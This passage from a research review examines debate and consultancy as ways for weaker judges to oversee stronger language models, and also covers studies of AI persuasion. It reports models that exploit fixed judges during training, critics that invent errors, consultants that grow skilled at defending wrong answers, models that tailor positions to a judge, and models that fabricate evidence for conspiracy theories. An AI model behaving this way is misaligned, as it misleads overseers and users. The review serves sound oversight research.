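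When GPT-4 took the experts' place, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which isn't a meaningful difference. Consultancy did well because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving people. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended a wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended a right one. A more capable model might be better at deception.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

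Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model then but far behind current ones, and they argued about a story that the judges couldn't read. The judges were either people or GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story either, picked the most persuasive.

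| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges who felt confident after a debate were usually correct. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds remained, and 94% of those were correct. Letting judges question the debaters did not affect the judges' accuracy.

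Khan and colleagues also asked whether more persuasive debaters make judges more or less accurate. They measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won, regardless of which side was right. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice and swapped sides. A tournament among 20 debaters gave each one an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share of debates equal to

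$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead in rating means winning about 64% of the time. Each debater also received separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions, the more persuasive debaters led judges to the right answer more often.

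With consultants, the trend went the other way. The more persuasive the consultant, the less accurate the judge. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let $w_T$ be the share of judges who agree with a consultant defending the right answer, and $w_F$ the share who agree with one defending the wrong answer. As the consultant defends each equally often,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w_T - w_F}{2}$$

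Suppose a consultant wins 90% of the time when arguing for the true answer ($w_T$) and 50% of the time when arguing for the false one ($w_F$). The consultant wins 70% of the time on average, and the judge is right 70% of the time. If practice raises $w_T$ to 95% and $w_F$ to 75%, the consultant wins 85% of the time, but the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. If the consultant won every time, the judge would be right only half the time. In a debate, one side wins only when the other loses, so better arguments can't raise both sides' win rates. The judge's accuracy depends on which side gains more from the extra skill.

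The consultants in the experiment improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. The same training may also make debate look more effective than it is, because it discouraged the models from lying, and some debaters conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer.

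Part of the trend among debaters comes from comparing strong models with weak ones. The choice of model affected a debater's rating more than anything else, and GPT-4-Turbo quoted the story more reliably than the other models. But judges' accuracy also tended to rise when the same model chose from more draft arguments, which is closer to optimising for approval.

### Ordinary approval is closer to consultancy

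*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Both get their arguments from one source, and nobody has a reason to reveal what it left out. The raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task were in this position too. A rater who compares two answers has a little more information, since the answers may disagree. But neither answer responds to the other, much like the independent arguments in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues.

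The evidence that persuasive debaters help judges doesn't support the idea that optimising a chatbot for approval makes it more truthful. The results for consultants are more relevant, and they suggest that it makes the chatbot less truthful. But the danger is probably smaller than they suggest, because Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the expert argues for a wrong answer half the time. A chatbot chooses its own answer and is usually right more than half the time.

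Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this more realistic case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They ran debates on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and models of equal or lesser ability as judges. In "open consultancy", the consultant defends the answer it chooses. In "open debate", one debater defends the answer it chooses and the other has to oppose it. Gemini chose the correct answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question.

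In open consultancy, judges found Gemini about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their approval was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting Gemini's wrong choices, but they also rejected more of its right ones.

These two effects can cancel out in a judge's overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time. A judge who accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, reaches the correct verdict 77% of the time. A judge who accepts 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones reaches the correct verdict 78% of the time. The two judges are almost equally accurate, but the second judge's false positive rate is a third lower. Only the second judge would reward the model more, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

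### When judges can see all the evidence

A debater who has read the story can help the judge just by quoting it. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate does more than this by including mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but often no more accurate than when they answered without help. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse with debate when it judged copies of itself. Even on questions about an article that only the debaters could see, judges did better when they were given the article instead of a debate.

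The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, but on questions without a hidden text, this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's rating.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A proposer solved the problem, and a critic read the solution and decided whether to agree with it, so neither model had to defend an answer it would have rejected. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, cutting the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing the proposer alone. In those pairings, the judge rejected correct solutions about as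 often with debate as without it.

In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also checked solutions less themselves once a critic had spoken. For example, Elasky and colleagues examined a sample of correct verdicts by the model gpt-oss-20B. It had checked the solution itself in 82% of the verdicts where it heard only the proposer, but in 31% of those where it also heard a critic. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

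Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so the debate looks much like the partial checking described earlier. With only five pairings, it's hard to separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from the effects of other differences between the models. The size of the gain also depended on the instructions, and in one pairing a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain by about half.

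### Judges who already have an opinion

People often judge claims they already have beliefs about, whereas readers of an unfamiliar story have no stake in the answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

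Judges in the consultancies often switched answers, in both directions. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, while judges who began with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Over all the consultancies, judges ended up agreeing with about 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. Judges were therefore easier to persuade of the truth, even without an opposing debater to defend it. Accuracy still didn't improve, because most judges started out right, so consultants, who were wrong half the time, had more chances to mislead judges than to correct them.

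Consultancy did the most harm to people with mainstream views, who went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of their debates. Sceptics improved with both methods, with no statistically significant difference between the two. In both groups, debate moved more people towards the truth than away from it, so it wasn't simply leading them back to their original opinions.

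Carro and colleagues published a larger test in October 2026. Each of 507 people judged only one debate or consultancy, and the claims were about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text to quote from. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

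Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Most of the 507 people took part in other versions of the experiment, and these percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The rise within that group is better supported than the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores, which could be due to chance.

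Results for model judges were mixed. Without any induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Most of these judges had already learned the subject well, so a debate could add little new information.

In another version, panels of model judges discussed the debate before giving a final verdict. The researchers used instructions to give some judges true beliefs and others false ones. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of seven copies showed a similar gap. In panels of different models, judges with the wrong answer were instead more likely than those with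 the right one to change their answers.

This result is a reason for caution about letting copies of one model deliberate, but it is weak evidence that falsehood is more persuasive in general, because the judges were arguing among themselves after the debate had finished. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may also have made the judges hold the false beliefs more firmly than the true ones. For panels of three, the difference between right and wrong judges was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the judges' confidence.

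### Rhetoric, speaking order and belief

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of rhetoric in debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits listeners' tendency to give too much weight to the first information they hear. Across 369 people, the rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from about 3 to 14.

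The estimates for the four techniques ran from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, because too few people saw each one. The researchers also kept a manipulated version only if it swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points are therefore not an estimate of the effect of typical jargon or padding. They may be a better guide to what happens under training, which also keeps whatever sways the judge.

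Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the order never changed within a story, so the culprit may simply have been easier to identify in the two stories where the accuser went first. Across both orders, people picked the culprit only about half the time, roughly what they would have scored by guessing between the two suspects.

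Judges who correctly identified which side had used a manipulation chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who gave other reasons were right 46% of the time. Drawing judges' attention to physical evidence might help, but nobody tested this, and careful readers may be more likely to mention such evidence.

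In most of these experiments, a debater defending the wrong answer also has reason to think that answer is false. Carro, Mester and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of belief in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) by using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no agreed answer. They asked four models the same questions repeatedly and in different words, and treated a stable answer as a belief. The models then debated 145 of these questions before a model judge, and all four won more often when they argued for what they believed.

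This seems to support the idea that sincerity has an advantage. But another model, which compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them or why, rated the ones that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. The wins may instead have come from the judge sharing the debaters' opinions, which is likely when models are trained on similar data. The judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, so the quality of the arguments can't have mattered much.

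When the researchers let the models choose a side and described a judge who disagreed with the models' beliefs, the models often switched to the side that the judge would favour. They did this much less when the researchers didn't describe the judge.

### Quotations, short texts and two fixed answers

The truth's advantage in the story experiments depends partly on the rules of the debate. Khan and colleagues tested how much the verified quotations contributed by running debates in three forms. Judges were least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because those defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges did better when debaters could also quote, and best when debaters could only quote, because the arguments around the quotations helped the dishonest side. This matches the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which people did best with passages and no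 arguments.

Without quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell which version to believe. Verified quotations may have no equivalent outside these experiments. A judge can look up a published study that a model cites, but much of what a model has learned has no source that anyone can easily check. Carro and colleagues' 2026 results are encouraging because people improved without verified quotations, though they ended up far less accurate than Khan and colleagues' judges.

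Short texts help the honest debater find a reply. A typical story in Khan and colleagues' experiment was about 7,000 tokens long, so each debater had all the evidence and could look for the passage an opponent had left out. The decisive evidence also tends to be short. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, even though the researchers had excluded questions that one or two sentences could settle. A question about the effects of a drug might depend on hundreds of studies, too many to quote in a short debate. The mathematical models of debate suggest that the correct answer could lose such a debate.

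With two fixed answers, one debater always has the truth to defend. Researchers also choose questions on which careful readers agree, so a judge who finds a fatal flaw in one answer can safely pick the other. When a user asks a question, both answers may be wrong, and refuting one then leads the judge to approve a different mistake. A critic like the one in Elasky and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because it can reject a solution without defending another. The judge can then withhold approval from a wrong answer but may still not know the right one.

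## Experiments that train models by debate

In the experiments described so far, the debating models had little or no practice at persuading the judge. Khan and colleagues' debaters chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts but did not learn from one debate to the next. Training is a harder test because each update builds on the arguments that won earlier. Over thousands of steps, a model can find weaknesses in the judge that would never show up in a few hundred finished debates.

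In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear gain from training models by debate. They had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters debate copies of itself on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Training favoured speeches that made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned on human verdicts, gave the right verdict 4 percentage points more often with trained debaters than with untrained ones. When they trained a lone consultant to persuade the same judge, the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

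The debaters also came to rely more on evidence. By the end of training, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words, while the consultants' contained 70% fewer, although the result for consultants was barely significant. Debaters who did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which they had never trained against (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

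Refutation contributed little, however. Averaged over the stages of training, judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with speeches from two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work, and 77% with a debate. Judges also did as well after one round of debate, when neither side had replied to the other, as after two. Most of the benefit came from having both sides' evidence to compare, so the experiment is weak support for the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. It also couldn't show whether debate makes a model answer truthfully, because the researchers assigned the answers.

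### A solver alone and a solver with a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which the model chooses its own answer. A solver writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, is trained as both solver and critic. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout and votes eight times on each solution. If six votes accept the solution, the solver scores 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

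The researchers had reference answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, solver alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
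| Judge, solver with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Reference answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the reference answers. That is only two percentage points, and the paper's statistics overstate the certainty of the difference because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The decline after the peak matters more, since a developer with no reference answers could easily train a lone solver for too long. However, some of the steadiness with a critic may come from slower training, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

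A little arithmetic shows what a critic can change. As before, let $a$ be the share of solutions that are right, $F$ the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $M$ the share of right solutions that it rejects. The solver's average reward is

$$a(1-M) + (1-a)F$$

so a right solution earns, on average, $1 - M - F$ more than a wrong one. If the judge rejects 10% of right solutions and accepts 40% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.5. A lone solver can increase its reward by becoming more accurate, but also by making its wrong solutions more convincing, which raises $F$. If $F$ reaches 85%, being right is worth only 0.05. A critic earns more by lowering $F$, which preserves the solver's incentive to be right.

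The solver trained without a critic learned ways of influencing the judge that had nothing to do with mathematics. One of them appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since training never altered the judge, the change must have come from what the solver wrote. The solver trained with a critic still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks.

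Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, as human raters often do. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster. In the other, the solver had to set out its work in short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and declined faster.

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems. The model trained on reference answers then did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The model trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward on new problems. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, because a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If that is right, training on a small number of exploitable problems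 could teach a trick that works on many others.

### Models told to give wrong answers

In the experiment closest to this report's question, Kenton and colleagues instructed solvers to give wrong answers but still rewarded them for convincing the judge. At first the solvers followed the instruction clumsily, jumping to answers that their working didn't support and sometimes mentioning that they were supposed to be wrong. As training continued, they stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as solvers that had never received it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem correctly was "the easier route to winning".

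This is direct evidence that approval can favour truth, even for a model that starts out giving false answers. But the conditions were favourable, because the judge could work out many answers itself and the solvers' false answers were easy to spot. The misalignment was also mild, since it came from an instruction in the prompt. Kenton and colleagues left the harder case, a model that has learned to mislead through earlier training, for later work.

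The result did not depend on debate either. A lone solver stopped following the instruction and then exploited the judge. At first, correct answers were the easiest way for it to earn reward, but once it was solving most of the problems it could, misleading the judge was the easiest way to earn more.

Critics did not become more honest in the same way. In some runs with a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The critic invented errors, the judge accepted them, and training didn't correct the behaviour. In other runs, they told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end.

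The difference arises because a solver can win by finding the correct answer, whereas a critic facing a correct solution can win only by misleading the judge. When the solver is right three quarters of the time, the critic is usually in that position.

### Critics that learn to bluff

A dishonest critic isn't necessarily a fault in the method, because what matters is whether the solver becomes more accurate. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that once the model is in use, they would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt.

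Bluffing becomes a problem when it succeeds too often. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. In the formula, bluffing raises $M$. If the judge rejects 98% of right solutions and 99% of wrong ones, being right raises the solver's chance of approval by only 0.01.

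Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented the collapse, but a critique that short may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

The judge's ability mattered too. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer work through most problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, including false claims about what the solution said, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy almost up to the level reached with the stronger judge. The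 improvement didn't come from a more honest debate, since the solver's replies used emphasis and accusations too. With the stronger judge, adding a reply made no difference.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to defend the truth. They stopped training the solver and used the reference answers to reward the critic. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic could recognise many of the errors but had trouble convincing the judge, so being able to identify a true claim didn't make the claim easy to defend. The judge's votes may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the judge may have tended to keep its first assessment.

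### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues report a less encouraging result from a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

The solver's accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse. Suppose that 70% of solutions are right, and that the judge rejects 10% of the right ones and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct 81% of the time. If the critic's bluffs make the judge reject 55% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones, the judge is correct only 60% of the time, but a right solution still earns 0.40 more on average than a wrong one, compared with 0.50 before. The solver loses much of its reward but only a fifth of its incentive to be right. Training fails when the bluffs work about equally well against right and wrong solutions, as they seem to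 have done in the runs without a word limit.

Several differences in design could explain why the critics in the two experiments behaved differently. Wells and colleagues used an easier set of problems, most of which their model could solve before training. Kenton and colleagues believe that this led Wells's team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic with so little room to reason is less likely to find a real mistake, but it can still raise a spurious objection, which takes hardly any reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' critics could reason at length in private but could show the judge only a short critique, which probably favoured finding errors over rhetoric. Their problems were also harder, so both solver and critic had more to learn. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

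The finished debates that Elasky and colleagues tested suggest another condition. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In those pairings, the judge's score for classifying solutions ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate didn't help, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

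This condition might explain why the benefit in Kenton and colleagues' experiment appeared during training. The critic model began slightly worse than the judge at solving problems and then overtook it, while the judge stayed the same. At the start, the critic may have had little useful information to give the judge. Kenton and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, testing debates between untrained models would underestimate what debate can do in training.

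Carro and colleagues doubted that fully automated debate training would be reliable, because debate seldom made weaker AI judges more accurate. Their debaters hadn't trained against the judges either, so the same consideration applies to their results. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the main benefit of debate was that the judge's verdicts didn't get worse the way they did with a lone solver, and only an experiment with training can measure that.

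Researchers also disagree about how weak the judge can be. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round of debate helped their weakened judge but not their stronger one. These findings may be compatible, since the weakened judge was a fairly capable model with its reasoning turned off and could still have been above that level.

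It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by having a model write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference.

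In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The difference may come from Arcadia's method, which chooses among solutions the model already writes and treats each question separately. This method can't show what happens when a solver gradually develops a trick that works on every question against an unchanging critic. Arcadia's main results also cover only 28 questions, and its judge had to give a verdict without any reasoning.

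### Checking the critic's claim

In all of these experiments, the critic is rewarded for what the judge accepts, so a successful bluff earns as much as a real objection. *Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic*, or *RLAC* (2025), describes a way to avoid this. In one test, a model writes a short biography, a critic picks out one claim that it expects to be wrong, and a separate program checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic is rewarded if the claim is wrong and the writer if it is right, so a false accusation earns the critic nothing, however forcefully it is worded.

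In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, and an opposing critic chose which facts to check. Training this way raised the share of stated facts that were correct from 65% to 89%. Training the same model to score well with a reward model raised it to only 72%. Checking every fact raised it to 87%, but took nearly six times as many checks. Because the critic chooses what to check, the writer can't rely on a particular kind of error going unnoticed. Critics that stayed fixed were less effective than those that kept learning. The method also needs some outside way to settle the disputed claim, which a developer may not have for a long research argument or a question of judgement.

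Even with an outside check, a model may not learn the behaviour the rules reward. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with hidden flaws. A stronger model checked the final claim in each debate. The estimator's probabilities never became reliably more accurate, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little connection to the claim they were supposed to support.

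Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training. But their models were small, their debates were shallow and the checking model's verdicts were noisy, any of which could have prevented learning. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a more capable model would fail in the same way. It does show that proving a strategy is best does not guarantee that training will find it.

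## Experiments on persuading people: whether accuracy helps

In the debate experiments, lone consultants who became more persuasive did so mainly by getting better at defending wrong answers. Other researchers have studied lone AI persuaders on a much larger scale. Most measured how much a conversation changes people's political opinions, and several also checked whether the AI's claims were true.

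### More claims, and more false ones

In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

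The researchers used GPT-4o to identify all 466,769 factual claims the models made. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and a score above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages, and their scores correlated closely with the automated ones (0.84).

Packing the conversation with facts worked best. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, and worked better than having it tell stories or appeal to the listener's values. But accuracy fell: with this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

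The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points and contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained roughly seven false claims and 16 true ones, compared with one false claim and five true ones in the average conversation.

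The false claims may have added nothing to persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but its persuasive effect was 0.7 points smaller, a difference that could be chance. Across all the conditions they tested, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims could therefore be a by-product of making many claims, if a model that has to keep producing facts runs short of ones it knows well.

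The fabrication test was weak, though. Even in a conversation with 25 claims, a difference of 2.5 percentage points is less than one extra false claim, which could hardly have changed many minds.

Part of the study comes close to training on approval. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Accuracy fell much more between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The study can't show which part of OpenAI's training was responsible.

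### What a correlation across conditions can show

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports contests between AI models and skilled human persuaders. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did.

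Volume seems to explain much of this advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its lead over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then.

The researchers also compared 13 groups of conversations, with persuaders ranging from untrained members of the public to unrestricted AI. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between the groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. If listeners could tell which claims were false, the number of accurate claims would probably be the better predictor.

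Suppose one persuader makes 40 claims, 30 of them accurate, and another makes 30 claims, all accurate. If the first changes more minds, the total number of claims predicts the difference, but the number of accurate claims doesn't. The first persuader may also have written longer messages or chosen better arguments, and we can't separate those differences from the effect of the ten false claims. With only 13 groups, one or two such cases could produce the gap between 0.75 and 0.89. The figures are good evidence that persuasive speakers make many claims, but much weaker evidence that accuracy is irrelevant. Slowing the AI down was a proper experiment, but it changed length, speed and the number of claims together, and wasn't designed to vary accuracy.

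Listeners' own ratings are more direct evidence. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, so a rater who went by that feeling would reward both.

### Accurate claims and a declared aim

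Models that make more claims aren't always less accurate. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a newer model, GPT-5.6, about 60 of the same political issues. They gave the model the same instruction to use facts and checked its claims in the same way. It made about 2.9 times as many claims per message as the models in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of its 12,681 claims were accurate. It moved opinion by 12.6 points.

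The researchers picked issues on which people were easy to persuade and tested only one model, so the two studies aren't a controlled comparison. Still, a model can evidently be persuasive and present many facts while making very few false claims, even if its selection of facts is one-sided.

The study's main purpose was to test warnings. A label identifying the chatbot as an AI made no difference, probably because 98% of those who saw no label already knew. A fuller warning showed people the chatbot's instructions and told them which position it would argue for and that it was supposed to hide its aim. This cut the change in opinion to 6.3 points. People who saw it argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative.

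Knowing a speaker's aim therefore makes the speaker less persuasive. But the warning led people to discount a speaker whose claims were nearly all accurate, and no group heard mostly false claims, so the study can't show whether warned listeners get better at telling true claims from false ones. If a warning lowers approval of true and false answers equally, it doesn't give true answers any more of an advantage.

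### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Political statements are often matters of opinion, so these studies could check only the claims used to support them. In other experiments, the AI argues for a conclusion that is itself true or false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. A model then argued for or against the theory. It was allowed to make up evidence, except in the version of the experiment that limited it to true statements.

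| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true statements | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
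| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When allowed to lie, the models were about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, debunking shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion shifted only 7% that far. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. When Costello and colleagues asked for a mock social media post, debunking changed what they were willing to share much more than promotion did. A rater who has to defend a verdict to others might be similarly careful, though nobody has tested this.

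Restricting GPT-4o to true statements cut its ability to promote the theories by roughly two thirds and left its ability to debunk them almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory, and belief fell. When it did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of the standard model's effect by paltering, which means choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

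This seems to conflict with the fabrication test on political issues, where more falsehood brought no extra persuasion. But accuracy changed much more here, by about 17 percentage points instead of 2.5, and the subject probably matters too. Most policy questions have real facts to cite on both sides, so a model gains little by inventing more. A false theory has fewer true facts in its favour, so a model that can't invent any has less to cite.

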